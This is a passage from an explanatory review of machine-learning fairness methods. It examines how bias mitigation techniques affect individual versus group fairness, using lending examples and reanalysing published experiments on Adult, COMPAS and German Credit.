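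In this version the classifier receives the protected attribute, so it can defeat the adversary by lowering every score in group 0 and raising every score in group 1. The average scores of the eight applicants are 0.665 in group 0 and 0.475 in group 1. Taking 0.095 from everyone in group 0 and adding it to everyone in group 1 makes the averages equal. Clark falls from 0.62 to 0.525 and Evans rises from 0.63 to 0.725, widening the gap between their scores from 0.01 to 0.20. With a cut-off of 0.60, the bank now lends to Adams, Brook, Evans and Ford, and equalised odds holds. Real training may settle on another solution, but the penalty doesn't discourage this one. A classifier without access to the protected attribute would have to use features that reveal it, and Clark's and Evans's scores would stay close because their features are almost the same.

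Reject-option classification is a post-processing method that gives favourable decisions to the disadvantaged group and unfavourable ones to the other group wherever the model is uncertain (Ghai, Mishra and Mueller, *Cascaded Debiasing*, 2022). The bank picks a band around its cut-off, say from 0.53 to 0.67. Clark, Evans and Ford have scores inside the band, so the bank refuses Clark, who belongs to group 0, and lends to Evans and Ford, who belong to group 1. Everybody else keeps the original decision.

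The outcome is the same as with the bank's two cut-offs of 0.70 and 0.50. The method separates the people closest to the line by group, even though they often resemble each other. A researcher who relied on the consistency score would see no change, because the score is 0.75 under both rules.

### Post-processing and the flip test

Islam and colleagues ran one of the broadest earlier comparisons. They tested 18 variants of 13 approaches on the Adult, COMPAS and German Credit datasets and compared them with an ordinary logistic regression. They measured individual fairness with the flip test.

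The three post-processing methods generally had worse flip scores than the pre-processing and in-processing methods. Their accuracy was also 2% to 5% lower on average when compared with those methods on the same fairness target. Islam and colleagues attribute the poor flip scores to post-processing using predictions and group membership but not the applicants' other features. If group membership helps decide the outcome, changing the group will often change the outcome.

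But some of the methods that did well passed the test trivially, by dropping the protected attribute before training. Islam and colleagues point out that these methods don't aim at individual fairness. They also call the test too rigid because it compares people who are identical except for the protected attribute, rather than people who are similar, but they left out measures that need a similarity metric. Their experiment therefore confirms that post-processing treats people differently by group, but it can't establish that pre- or in-processing treats similar people more alike.

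The data they used cast some doubt on these results. Their COMPAS file has 7,214 people, the same number as the file in which Barenstein found surplus reoffenders, so it may have the same problem. Their comparison of men and women in German Credit relies on that dataset's faulty record of sex.

### Better scores from approving everybody

Biswas and Rajan (2020), in *Do the Machine Learning Models on a Crowd Sourced Platform Exhibit Bias?*, tested 40 highly rated models that practitioners had written and posted on Kaggle, a website where data scientists share code. There were eight models for each of five datasets: German Credit, Adult, a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign, loan applications to Home Credit, and the passengers of the Titanic. They applied seven mitigation methods to every model and published scores, including consistency and the Theil index, from before and after the most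 successful one.

Adversarial debiasing performed best for six of the eight German Credit models, and consistency rose in all six. In five of them, however, the published figures are what a bank would get by approving every applicant without a model. The gaps between groups in acceptance rates and true positive rates are exactly 0, consistency is 1, and accuracy is about 70%, which is the share of good loans in the data. Biswas and Rajan concluded that the method was effective on German Credit without losing performance.

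Some of the results for Adult look similar. The table below shows four models. Biswas and Rajan reported consistency as a logarithm, and their values have been converted back here. The shares of favourable predictions are estimates from the published accuracy, the F1 score and the share of favourable outcomes in the data.

| Dataset and method | Accuracy | Favourable predictions | Consistency | Theil index |
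|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, adversarial debiasing | 0.743 → 0.709 | 79% → 100% | 0.75 → 1.00 | 0.142 → 0.057 |
| Adult, adversarial debiasing | 0.846 → 0.787 | 21% → 4% | 0.79 → 0.99 | 0.119 → 0.232 |
| Adult, reject option | 0.845 → 0.261 | 21% → 98% | 0.96 → 0.98 | 0.127 → 0.040 |
| Adult, reject option | 0.869 → 0.805 | 21% → 37% | 0.93 → 0.90 | 0.107 → 0.082 |

In the third row, the corrected model predicts a high income for almost everyone and is wrong about three people in four, yet both measures of individual fairness improve. In the second row, the model predicts a high income for hardly anyone. Consistency rises, but the Theil index nearly doubles because it penalises wrongful refusals much more heavily than wrongful approvals. In the last row, the model moves away from refusing most people, and both scores fall. The consistency column alone would suggest that adversarial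 debiasing made Adult models much fairer to individuals.

Excluding Home Credit, the reject-option method was the most successful one for 14 models. In 11 of them, one of the two measures improved and the other got worse. Consistency rose in seven models and fell in seven, while the Theil index improved in six and worsened in eight. Home Credit is excluded because five of its eight models have a Theil index of 0 or 0.001, which is impossible for models that misclassified between 8% and 34% of people.

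Reweighing was the most successful method for seven models, and in all seven consistency stayed the same to three decimal places. The gaps in true positive rates and in average error rates also stayed exactly the same, but the gap in acceptance rates narrowed in six of the seven. One would expect this pattern if the predictions had not changed and the software had merely used the new weights when calculating acceptance rates. If so, these results don't show whether reweighing changes how people are treated, and the unchanged consistency is not evidence that it has no effect on individual fairness.

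### Combining methods from several stages

Ghai and colleagues tested whether combining mitigation methods works better than using one. They ran nine methods (two pre-processing, four in-processing and three post-processing) individually and in 50 combinations on the Adult, German Credit, COMPAS and bank marketing datasets. All the models were linear, and each experiment used three random splits of the data.

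Group fairness improved as mitigation methods were added. The share of group measures with a gap below 0.01 rose from 2% with no mitigation to 12% with three methods. Consistency also rose slightly, but the Theil index got worse. Accuracy fell with each added method, which probably explains much of the change in the Theil index.

The average acceptance rate doesn't explain the rise in consistency. Without any correction, the models gave favourable predictions to 34% of the disadvantaged group and 46% of the other group. Three corrections raised the overall rate by 7 percentage points, which brought it closer to 50%, where random decisions are least likely to agree. But these rates are averages over four datasets, so a model could still have approved or refused nearly everybody in one of them.

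Ghai and colleagues also ranked the 59 corrections and the uncorrected model on every measure. Only seven corrections had a better Theil index than the model with no correction. On consistency, at least ten did better and at least ten did worse, and the choice of method mattered more than the number of methods:

- All of the ten highest scores for consistency came from optimised preprocessing, alone or combined with other methods. This method rewrites both features and labels in the training data to weaken the link between group and outcome.
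- Nine of the ten lowest scores came from corrections that included equalised-odds post-processing. On its own, this method ranked 56th out of 60.

Equalised-odds post-processing probably did poorly because it changes some decisions at random, with probabilities that depend on the group and the original prediction. Suppose it reverses 20% of the approvals in one group. Two applicants from that group with identical files, both originally approved, then have a 32% chance of getting different decisions. Reject-option classification treats similar people differently if they belong to different groups, but it treats similar people in the same group alike unless the edge of the band falls between them.

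The good result for optimised preprocessing is harder to interpret. One combination that used it ranked third on consistency and 54th on the Theil index. Ghai and colleagues also had trouble running the method on the bank marketing data, so its average may cover fewer datasets than the other methods' averages do.

Consistency also seems to depend heavily on the dataset. Among the uncorrected models, its rank correlation with the F1 score was −0.986, so models with higher F1 scores almost always had lower consistency. Datasets with few favourable outcomes could produce this pattern, because they make a high F1 score harder to reach and neighbours more likely to receive the same prediction.

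### Newer experiments on training data

Most newer experiments change the data before training. Oldfield and colleagues compared four pre-processing methods and reported the consistency of the training labels, not of a model's predictions.

| | Adult | COMPAS | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of original labels | 0.719 | 0.595 | 0.661 |
| After reweighing | 0.719 | 0.595 | 0.661 |
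| After optimised preprocessing | 0.700 | 0.610 | 0.644 |
| After learned fair representations | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Favourable labels, original | 23.9% | 53.0% | 70.0% |
| Favourable labels, after learned fair representations | 9.5% | 3.1% | 100% |

Reweighing could not have changed these scores, because it leaves every feature and label unchanged. Learned fair representations, the method for which Zemel and colleagues introduced consistency, replaces each person's record with a mixture of a few typical ones. It reached a perfect consistency score on all three datasets. On German Credit, it did so by labelling all 1,000 borrowers as good risks. On COMPAS, it left 161 favourable labels out of 5,278, and random labels at that rate would already score about 0.94. Adult is the only dataset where much of the gain exceeds what chance would give, since random labels at the new rate would score about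 0.83. Oldfield and colleagues warn that such extreme shifts may make the data unusable.

Optimised preprocessing changed the share of favourable labels by at most slightly more than one percentage point, so the acceptance rate does not explain the method's small gain on COMPAS or its small losses on the other two datasets. Its top ranking in Ghai and colleagues' experiment therefore does not hold for the labels themselves.

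Asudeh, Asoodeh and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Binning for Fairness-aware Attribute Representation*, made a more modest change, to the ranges that organisations often substitute for exact values before sharing data. Ordinary ranges can separate people by group. If women earn less than men, for example, the lowest income range will contain mostly women. Unbiased binning moves the boundaries so that each range has nearly the same mix of groups as the whole dataset.

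Asudeh and colleagues tested this method on German Credit, dividing age, loan amount and loan duration into six ranges each. When they cut the imbalance in the ranges by about half, a logistic regression's gap in acceptance rates between men and women shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 0.5, while consistency fell from 0.974 to 0.958. A second type of model gave similar results, with consistency falling from 0.974 to 0.962. The researchers call the decrease in consistency negligible and conclude that the method improves group fairness without substantially affecting individual fairness.

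The acceptance rate makes that conclusion less secure. The published gaps and ratios imply that the logistic regression gave favourable predictions to about 86% of people before the change and 94% after it. Random decisions would have a consistency of about 0.76 at the lower rate and 0.89 at the higher one. On a scale where chance is 0% and perfect consistency is 100%, the model therefore fell from about 89% to about 63%. By this measure, individual fairness fell noticeably, and the rise in approvals hid most of the fall. The experiment covers one small dataset and depends on the unreliable record of borrowers' sex.

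The 2025 audit of anonymisation, *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?*, also involves ranges. Anonymisation protects privacy and is not a mitigation method, but it shows how easily individual fairness scores can improve. The audit covers three techniques that make records less precise, or delete them, until nobody stands out. Under the best known, k-anonymity, every person has the same record as at least k − 1 others.

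On the Adult dataset, two scores that compare people with their 100 nearest neighbours improved as k rose in k-anonymity, and one showed almost no unfairness once k reached 10. But at k = 100, the gap in true positive rates between men and women had grown from 0.2 to nearly 0.8. A third score, which estimates the largest Lipschitz ratio, got worse under k-anonymity for k from 2 to 50 and improved under some of the other settings.

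The audit attributes the gains to records becoming more alike. If a bank replaces exact incomes with ranges of $10,000, then Clark at $43,000, Evans at $43,500 and somebody at $49,900 all have the same recorded income. A model has to treat them alike if their other entries also match. The score rises because the data no longer contain the differences between these people, whether or not those differences should have counted. The researchers recommend checking particular cases before claiming that fairness has improved.

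In *FAIRPLAY*, Behzad, Singh and colleagues (2025) report the largest gains. Their software, FairPlay, shows up to five people a diagram of which characteristics influence a decision. They negotiate by taking turns to strengthen or weaken each influence, and the software rewrites the training data to match. Four groups of five volunteers, acting as employer, manager, co-worker, union representative and hiring agency, used it on 4,000 invented job candidates.

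| | Neighbours with a different outcome | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 22.11% | 0.76 |
| Group 1 | 0.28% | 0.63 |
| Group 2 | 3.21% | 0.69 |
| Group 3 | 1.73% | 0.63 |
| Group 4 | 0.04% | 0.63 |

The published accuracy and F1 scores suggest that the models did not reach near-perfect agreement between neighbours by hiring almost everybody or almost nobody. If Behzad and colleagues calculated F1 in the usual way, the models in groups 1, 3 and 4 hired between 15% and 52% of candidates. Choosing candidates at random at those rates would give at least a quarter of neighbours a different outcome.

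A more likely explanation is that the decisions became simpler. All four groups weakened most of the influences, especially those of age, race and gender. The study also reduced every characteristic to two values, such as high or low work experience. A rule that depends on a few such characteristics gives the same answer to everybody who shares them. This is closer to real individual fairness than approving everyone, if the remaining characteristics are the right ones. But the candidates were fictional, the players were volunteers with no real stake in the outcome, and accuracy fell by 0.07 to 0.13.

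### Ranking job candidates

Recruiters often need a ranked list instead of a yes-or-no decision. *A Study of Pre-processing Fairness Intervention Methods for Ranking People* (Rus, Yates and de Rijke, 2024) tested three pre-processing methods on two collections of real profiles, one from the job site XING and one of biographies from the web. The study measured individual fairness by checking whether differences in the exposure candidates get from their rank match the distances between their features, with 1 as the best score.

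On the biographies, the methods raised the share of the under-represented gender in the top ten from 20% to between 22% and 27%, but the individual fairness score stayed at 0.72 with every method. On the XING profiles, the score was 0.85 or 0.86 throughout. Rus and colleagues conclude that the methods make rankings more diverse without affecting individual fairness.

Rus and colleagues also ran FA\*IR, a post-processing method that reserves places near the top of a ranking for a disadvantaged group. At its strongest setting, it raised the group's share of the top ten biographies from 20% to 77%, but the individual fairness score stayed at 0.72. If such a large reshuffle leaves the score unchanged to two decimal places, the score probably cannot detect the smaller effects of the other methods. Their finding about pre-processing may therefore reflect the measure they used more than the effect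 of pre-processing itself.

### Results by stage

The table lists the verdicts for each stage and how a changed acceptance rate may have contributed to them. The verdict depends on the measure used, consistency or the Theil index, for optimised preprocessing, adversarial debiasing, reject-option classification and combined methods.

| Stage | Method | Effect on individual fairness, by measure | Could the acceptance rate explain it? |
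|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-processing | Reweighing | Unchanged on consistency and almost unchanged on the Theil index | No, but the predictions may not have changed at all |
| Pre-processing | Learned fair representations | Improved on consistency of labels | Yes, fully on German Credit and largely on COMPAS |
| Pre-processing | Optimised preprocessing | Predictions improved on consistency and worsened on the Theil index; labels improved on one dataset and worsened on two | Not for the labels; unclear for the predictions |
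| Pre-processing | Unbiased binning | Slightly worsened on consistency | More approvals probably hid a larger fall |
| Pre-processing | FairPlay | Greatly improved on agreement between neighbours | Probably not |
| Pre-processing | Three methods for ranking people | Unchanged on exposure | Does not apply; the measure may be too insensitive |
| In-processing | Adversarial debiasing | Improved on consistency in all eight models outside Home Credit; on the Theil index, improved in six and worsened in two | Yes, in at least six of the eight |
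| Post-processing | Reject-option classification | On consistency, improved in seven models and worsened in seven; on the Theil index, improved in six and worsened in eight | Yes, in some models |
| Post-processing | Equalised-odds post-processing | Worsened on consistency and the Theil index | Possibly, but random changes are a likelier cause of the fall in consistency |
| Post-processing | Three methods together | Worse than the other stages on the flip test | No, the test reacts to the use of group membership |
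| Several stages | Combined methods | Slightly improved on consistency and worsened on the Theil index | Not on average |

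## Why can equalising outcomes between groups separate similar people?

Most mitigation methods try to equalise a group statistic, and nothing in their objective keeps similar people together. Benítez-Peña and colleagues write the typical training objective of a method that pursues both kinds of fairness as a sum of three terms:

prediction error + λ_G · (unfairness between groups) + λ_I · (unfairness between similar individuals)

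The weights λ_G and λ_I set how much group and individual unfairness count, respectively. A method that aims only at demographic parity or equalised odds has no term for individual unfairness.

The missing term would do little harm if closing a gap between groups never moved similar people apart, but it often does.

### One cut-off or two

Suppose a bank has the same number of applicants from groups A and B and wants to lend to half of all applicants. Scores in group A are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1.0, and scores in group B from 0 to 0.8. The table compares using a single cut-off with using a separate cut-off for each group. Two applicants count as similar if their scores are within 0.1 of each other.

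| | One cut-off, 0.5 | Cut-offs of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate, group A | 62.5% | 50% |
| Acceptance rate, group B | 37.5% | 50% |
| Similar pairs within a group who get opposite decisions | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Similar pairs from different groups who get opposite decisions | 8.3% | 33.3% |

The separate cut-offs achieve demographic parity. But the bank now refuses everyone in group A who scores between 0.4 and 0.6 and accepts everyone in group B with the same scores. People with these scores make up a quarter of each group. Decisions within each group are as consistent as before, so all the added inconsistency is between groups.

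Any cut-off separates some people with similar scores, but using a different cut-off for each group also separates some people with identical scores, which violates the Lipschitz condition for every value of L.

Other group criteria have a similar effect. Suppose each score is the applicant's true chance of repaying. With the single cut-off, the bank lends to 78% of the applicants in group A who would repay and 61% of those in group B. Cut-offs of about 0.57 for group A and 0.44 for group B would bring both figures to 70%, which satisfies equal opportunity. Two applicants with the same score between those cut-offs would still get opposite decisions if they belonged to different groups, although this range is narrower than under demographic parity.

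### The general argument

Benítez-Peña and colleagues give a general version of this argument. Take a finished model and look for the correction T that makes its predictions independent of group membership while changing them as little as possible. If the original predictions were not already independent of group, T has to use group membership. For some prediction ŷ, therefore,

T(ŷ, A) ≠ T(ŷ, B)

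Two people who both had the prediction ŷ before correction are at distance zero, so the Lipschitz condition allows their corrected predictions to differ by at most L · 0 = 0. Their corrected predictions do differ, so the condition is violated for every value of L.

In the example, the smallest correction, measured by squared changes, gives people at the same percentile of their groups the average of their scores. The median applicant has 0.6 in group A and 0.4 in group B, so both get 0.5. Group B trails by 0.2 at every percentile, so the correction subtracts 0.1 from every score in group A and adds 0.1 to every score in group B. A cut-off of 0.5 on the corrected scores then accepts the same people as the separate cut-offs.

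The argument depends on T being the smallest correction. A bank could instead accept only people who score between 0.4 and 0.8, whichever group they belong to. It would lend to half of each group and treat people with the same score alike, but it would refuse the highest-scoring quarter of group A. Parity is therefore compatible with treating equally scored people alike, but in this example only under rules that no lender would want.

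Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, prove that partial corrections also violate a Lipschitz condition that ignores group. The result covers every correction that gives the best trade-off between accuracy and parity, however little of the gap it closes, unless the predictions already satisfy parity. It assumes that the corrected model can give a prediction for any score in either group, even a score that nobody in the data has. In the example, closing half the gap means moving each group's scores by 0.05 instead of 0.1. Two applicants from different groups who both scored 0.5 then end up at 0.45 and 0.55, although the condition requires equal scores for people at distance zero.

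The coarser definition with two tolerances allows more correction. Suppose it requires people within 0.1 of each other to receive corrected scores within 0.2. Closing half the gap adds at most 0.1 to the difference between two people's scores, so the bank can close half the gap but no more. Xu and Strohmer prove that some partial correction is always possible when the tolerance on predictions is larger than the tolerance on people. Their result applies to scores, so a cut-off applied afterwards still produces opposite decisions for similar people.

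### The premise about similarity

This argument assumes that the similarity metric ignores group membership. Benítez-Peña and colleagues make this explicit by defining similarity only on the non-sensitive features. If the metric includes group membership, two people with the same score but from different groups may not be at distance zero.

Suppose the bank compares people by their rank within their own group. An applicant in group A with a score of 0.6 and an applicant in group B with a score of 0.4 are both at the median, so they now count as equals. The separate cut-offs treat equals alike under this standard, because they accept the top half of each group. The bank's cut-off of 0.5 now treats some equals differently, because it accepts people in group A from the 37.5th percentile upwards but people in group B only from the 62.5th. A quarter of each group lies between those percentiles,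 where applicants in group A are accepted and their equals in group B are rejected. The separate cut-offs split the same share of each group when people were compared by score.

Xu and Strohmer call the two standards absolute similarity (a person's position in the whole population) and relative similarity (their position in their own group). Using rank within a group can be reasonable. Kearns, Roth and Wu (2017), in *Meritocratic Fairness for Cross-Population Selection*, use it for a university department hiring across research fields, where citation counts and the style of reference letters vary too much to compare directly. They also mention admissions tests, because only some groups can afford preparation courses and repeated attempts.

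Ranks are hard to estimate when a group is small. The best candidate in one field this year might be mediocre by the standards of a typical year. Kearns and colleagues prove that if a department must almost never favour a candidate with a lower true rank, even slightly, it can do no better than choose at random. If the department may violate this rule by a small amount, the loss in quality shrinks as the candidate pool grows.

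### How large a gap individual fairness allows

Conversely, Dwork and colleagues asked how unequally an individually fair classifier can treat two groups. Their answer uses the earthmover distance between the groups. If we picture each group as a pile of earth, with more earth where more people have similar features, this is the smallest average distance we have to move the earth in one pile to give it the shape of the other.

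Their theorem concerns randomised classifiers that satisfy the Lipschitz condition with L = 1, when D is total variation distance:

largest possible gap in acceptance rates ≤ earthmover distance between the groups

If no two people are more than 1 apart, the two sides are equal, so some individually fair classifier reaches the limit.

In the example, let the distance between two people be the difference in their scores. Raising every score in group B by 0.2 reproduces group A, and no other way of doing so has a smaller average change in score, so the earthmover distance is 0.2. Each applicant in group B can be paired with an applicant in group A who scores 0.2 more. Under the condition, the chances of a loan within each pair can differ by at most 0.2, so the average chances in the two groups can't differ by more than 0.2. A bank that uses each person's score as their chance of a loan reaches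 this limit, with average chances of 60% in group A and 40% in group B. The single cut-off has a gap of 25 percentage points, which can exceed the limit because a hard cut-off does not satisfy the condition.

The bound is proportional to L, so a weaker condition allows a larger gap. With L = 3, individual fairness would allow a gap of up to 60 points. When the groups are close together, individual fairness guarantees near-parity without any correction. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) concludes that combining the two kinds of fairness is difficult when the groups are very different, especially when their averages differ.

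The distance between the groups also depends on the metric. If the bank compares applicants by their rank within their own group, every person in group B has an exact match in group A, and the earthmover distance is zero. Every individually fair classifier then satisfies demographic parity.

### Fair affirmative action

When two groups are far apart under the similarity metric, individual fairness permits a decision-maker to mistreat one of them. Dwork and colleagues describe a population in which a minority makes up 10% and the metric divides people into two distant clusters, roughly by credit score. The lower cluster contains 90% of the minority and an equal number of people from the majority, which is only 10% of the majority. The Lipschitz condition allows a lender to offer this cluster worse terms. It also allows a lender that dislikes the minority to send the whole cluster a hostile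 message, which would drive away most of the minority but only a tenth of the majority customers.

Adding parity to the full Lipschitz condition creates the opposite problem, because the lender would have to treat nearly everybody alike, regardless of credit. Parity would require minority applicants to have about the same chance of the good offer as the majority. The Lipschitz condition would then require their majority neighbours in the lower cluster to have that chance as well.

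Dwork and colleagues therefore propose what they call fair affirmative action. It insists on parity, keeps the Lipschitz condition within each group and relaxes it between groups:

1. Match each member of the minority with a random mixture of people from the majority. The matches must cover the majority evenly, similar minority members must get similar mixtures, and the total distance should be as small as possible.
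2. Find the least costly individually fair classifier for the majority alone. The cost of each decision includes the lender's expected loss on the minority members matched with that person.
3. Give each minority member the average treatment of the people they are matched with.

A simplified version with one match per person shows the effect in the running example. Each applicant in group B is matched with the one in group A who scores 0.2 more. If the bank sets the chance of a loan in group A at the score minus 0.1, the chance in group B is the score plus 0.1. Both groups average 50%, and the condition holds within each group with L = 1. But an applicant with a score of 0.5 has a 40% chance in group A and a 60% chance in group B.

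The method limits this unfairness without removing it. A minority member's treatment can still differ from a majority member's by more than the distance between them. Dwork and colleagues prove that the largest such excess for each minority member, averaged over the minority, is at most the average distance in the matching, which is 0.2 in the simplified example. Matching also stops a bank from choosing carefully in group A and carelessly in group B, because strong applicants in group B get the same treatment as strong applicants in group A.

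Dwork and colleagues give two reasons that might justify relaxing comparisons between groups. The information used to compare people across groups may be less reliable than the information used to compare people within a group. The metric may also miss potential that people lacked the resources to develop, in which case the strongest members of a disadvantaged group really do resemble the strongest members of the other group. A regulator who believes this could instead change the metric until the earthmover distance between the groups is small enough for individual fairness to imply parity.

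### Beliefs about what the data reflect

Whether the bank should compare scores or ranks depends on why group B scores lower. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, separate the qualities a decision ought to depend on, which they call the construct space, from the features that somebody has recorded, which they call the observed space. A college may care about perseverance but have only the results of a questionnaire. Nobody can observe the construct space directly, so any claim about fairness needs an assumption about it. They discuss two:

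- "What you see is what you get" means that distances between people in the records are close to the true distances.
- "We're all equal" means that the groups have nearly the same distribution of the true qualities, so any large gap in the records comes from how society or the measurement process treats the groups.

Friedler and colleagues prove that if the records are accurate, a mechanism that treats people with similar records similarly also treats truly similar people similarly. If the groups are equal, a mechanism that equalises outcomes between groups avoids discrimination. Neither guarantee holds under the other's assumption.

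To see what happens in between, suppose group A's scores are accurate and group B's are too low by the same amount for everybody. The table gives the cut-offs that accept half of all applicants and treat true equals alike. It then gives the share of each group that the bank's two original rules would separate from true equals in the other group.

| True gap between groups | Right cut-offs for A and B | Acceptance rates for A and B | Separated by one cut-off, 0.5 | Separated by cut-offs of 0.6 and 0.4 |
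|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (scores are accurate) | 0.50 and 0.50 | 62.5% and 37.5% | 0% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 56.25% and 43.75% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 0 (groups are equal) | 0.60 and 0.40 | 50% and 50% | 25% | 0% |

In the middle row, the single cut-off disadvantages group B and the separate cut-offs disadvantage group A, so neither of the bank's two rules is fair. Friedler and colleagues acknowledge that when groups truly differ and the records exaggerate the difference, equalising outcomes discriminates against the group that performs better.

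Better data can't always settle the question. Friedler and colleagues allow a second reading of "we're all equal", in which the groups may really differ, but for reasons outside people's control that a decision-maker should disregard. Even with perfect records, two colleges could treat the same gap in grades differently because they disagree about the purpose of admission. A college that wants to admit students on their achievements so far may accept the gap, while one that wants to offset class background will correct for it.

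### Is the conflict real?

Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that individual and group fairness don't rest on conflicting principles. Binns attributes the conflict to the "blunt application" of fairness measures by people who haven't stated what injustice they are trying to correct. The maxim that like cases deserve like treatment leaves open which features make cases alike. Two people from different groups count as similar only if someone has decided to ignore group membership, and that decision needs its own justification.

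Binns pairs each belief about the source of a gap with a version of both kinds of fairness:

| Belief about the gap | Individual fairness | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|
| It comes from personal choices | Metric on the recorded features | Equal calibration |
| It comes from unjust structures | Metric adjusted for group | Demographic parity |

Equal calibration means that a given score corresponds to the same chance of repaying a loan in every group. If a college believes that disadvantage lowers admissions test scores by 100 points, an adjusted metric might treat a disadvantaged applicant's 1500 as similar to another applicant's 1600.

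In the running example, the metric and group measure in each pairing are compatible. If the bank believes the scores are accurate, the single cut-off fits both the recorded metric and equal calibration. If it attributes the whole gap to injustice, it adds 0.2 to every score in group B and applies a cut-off of 0.6 to everybody. It then lends to half of each group and gives the same answer to people with equal adjusted scores. The conflict appears only when the bank takes its metric from one row of the table and its group measure from the other.

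An applicant in group A who scores 0.5 and loses a loan to somebody in group B with the same score may still object. Binns answers that this applicant is really disputing the belief behind the adjustment. This reply is fair if the bank has stated that belief and can defend it. In Binns's lending example, bank clerks have been more lenient with men about late payments, and women are more often single parents with unpredictable expenses. The clerks' leniency distorts the repayment records, and better record-keeping could reveal how much. Unpredictable expenses may actually make repayment less likely, so the bank has to decide whether it should bear that cost.

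Parity can still conflict with the adjusted metric when injustice explains only part of a gap. If the bank attributes 0.1 of the 0.2 gap to injustice, the adjusted metric leads to acceptance rates of about 56% and 44%, so imposing parity would again separate people whom that metric treats as equals. In this example, adding the same number to every score in one group equalises acceptance rates at every cut-off only because the two groups' scores have the same spread. If the distributions had different shapes, the adjustment would have to vary by percentile.

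Binns's argument also affects how to read a consistency score. An experimenter who equalises acceptance rates and then compares neighbours on the original features treats the gap between groups as unjust when correcting the model but as accurate when scoring it. A lower score can then mean either that the method separated people who are truly similar, or that it gave similar outcomes to people whom the original features wrongly made look different. The experimenter cannot tell which without deciding how much of the gap is real, and imposing demographic parity in effect assumes that none of it is.

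## Do group corrections choose arbitrarily among individuals?

A group criterion does not determine which members of a group get the favourable decisions. With its two cut-offs, the bank in the first section lent to two of the four applicants in each group, one who would repay and one who would default. Sixteen sets of decisions would do this. All of them satisfy demographic parity and equalised odds and have the same accuracy, but each of the eight applicants gets a loan in half of them. If each group had ten people who would repay and ten who would default, and the bank lent to five of each kind, there would be about four billion such sets. The choice among them may depend on the mitigation method, on random numbers in training or on a coin toss.

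### Equalised odds by coin toss

When Hardt and colleagues' post-processing method has only a model's yes-or-no predictions, it calculates separate probabilities of reversing an approval or a refusal in each of two groups. *Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness* (2018) explains that the method then randomly selects whose predictions to reverse.

Suppose a model approves 80% of good borrowers and 30% of defaulters in group 0, but 72% and 27% in group 1. Reversing a random 10% of the approvals in group 0 lowers its rates to 72% and 27%, so equalised odds holds. But two identical applicants from group 0 whom the model originally approved now get different decisions 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). The reversals also don't depend on scores, so the strongest approved applicant is as likely to lose a loan as someone who barely qualified.

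Small, Sokol and colleagues (2023) explain in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* why a second version of the method, which uses the model's scores, still makes some decisions at random. Each cut-off gives a group one pair of true positive and false positive rates, and equalised odds requires the same pair in every group. With more than two groups, a single cut-off per group rarely achieves this unless the bank approves everyone or no one. The method therefore uses two cut-offs for a group. It refuses everyone below the lower one, approves everyone above the upper one and approves people in between with a fixed probability. This makes decisions less accurate in groups whose scores predict repayment well, so that their error rates match those of the group whose scores predict it worst.

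Small and colleagues applied this rule to US credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute. For white applicants, the cut-offs were 25 and 50 on a 100-point scale, and those scoring in between had a 50% chance of a loan. An applicant at 49.5 had the same chance as one at 25, who was 6.6 times as likely to default. An applicant at 24.5 had no chance, though they were only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one at 25.

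Their alternative makes the chance of approval rise continuously from 0 at the lower cut-off to 1 at the upper one, with new cut-offs chosen so that equalised odds still holds. The simplest version consists of two straight lines. If the cut-offs are t₀ and t₁ and the average chance between them is p, the lines meet at a score of t₀ + (1 − p)(t₁ − t₀), where the chance of approval is p. For white applicants, the published values (t₀ = 9.5, t₁ = 52 and p = 0.348) give these chances:

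| Credit score | Fixed probability | Rising probability |
|---|---|---|
| 24.5 | 0% | 19% |
| 25 | 50% | 19% |
| 49.5 | 50% | 89% |
| 50 | 100% | 91% |

The change barely affects accuracy or group fairness. In tests on the credit scores and COMPAS, accuracy changed by less than 0.03 percentage points, and the remaining violation of equalised odds stayed below 0.0003.

But the decisions are still random. The straight-line version widens the range of scores with an uncertain outcome from 25 points to 42.5 for white applicants and narrows it from 61.5 points to 22 for black applicants. Hispanic applicants, whose scores predicted repayment least accurately, keep a single cut-off of 30, so their chance of approval still jumps from 0% to 100% at that score.

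Applicants with the same score still have different chances if they belong to different groups. At a score of 35, the published values imply a chance of about 22% for Asian applicants, 32% for white applicants, 93% for black applicants and 100% for Hispanic applicants. Small and colleagues don't count this as a violation because they treat people from different groups as dissimilar. Their method therefore makes treatment smoother within most groups but does not resolve the conflict between group criteria and similar treatment across groups.

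### Which people each method affects

Methods that involve no coin toss can also differ in whom they affect. Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, propose a framework called FRAME, which compares a corrected model with the original one on five dimensions:

- Impact size is the share of people whose prediction changed.
- Change direction is the balance between changes for the better and for the worse.
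- Decision rates are the shares of each group that the corrected model accepts, or its error rates if the target is equalised odds.
- Affected subpopulations are the kinds of people whose predictions changed.
- Neglected subpopulations are parts of the population, such as an age group, in which the model is still unfair.

Krco and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network on each of five datasets, then applied several mitigation methods. They tuned the methods to reach similar accuracy and group fairness where possible, and ran each ten times. The table gives the share of predictions that changed when the target was demographic parity.

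| Method | Adult, average run | Adult, in all ten runs | COMPAS, average run | COMPAS, in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned fair representations | 11.7% | 2.4% | 24.5% | 3.3% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 11.6% | 4.2% | 16.5% | 1.5% |
| Exponentiated gradient reduction | 18.9% | 0.1% | 31.1% | 29.7% |
| Reject-option classification | 11.2% | 11.2% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| Separate cut-offs for each group | 8.6% | 8.5% | 16.0% | 13.5% |

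On Adult, adversarial debiasing changed about one prediction in nine in each run, but only about one person in 24 had a changed prediction in every run. Reject-option classification involves no randomness, so it always changed the same people's predictions. Exponentiated gradient reduction, an in-processing method that produces a random mixture of models, changed almost nobody's prediction consistently. It was also less accurate, at 77% against 82% to 83% for the first two methods and reject-option classification, so it was not an equally good alternative.

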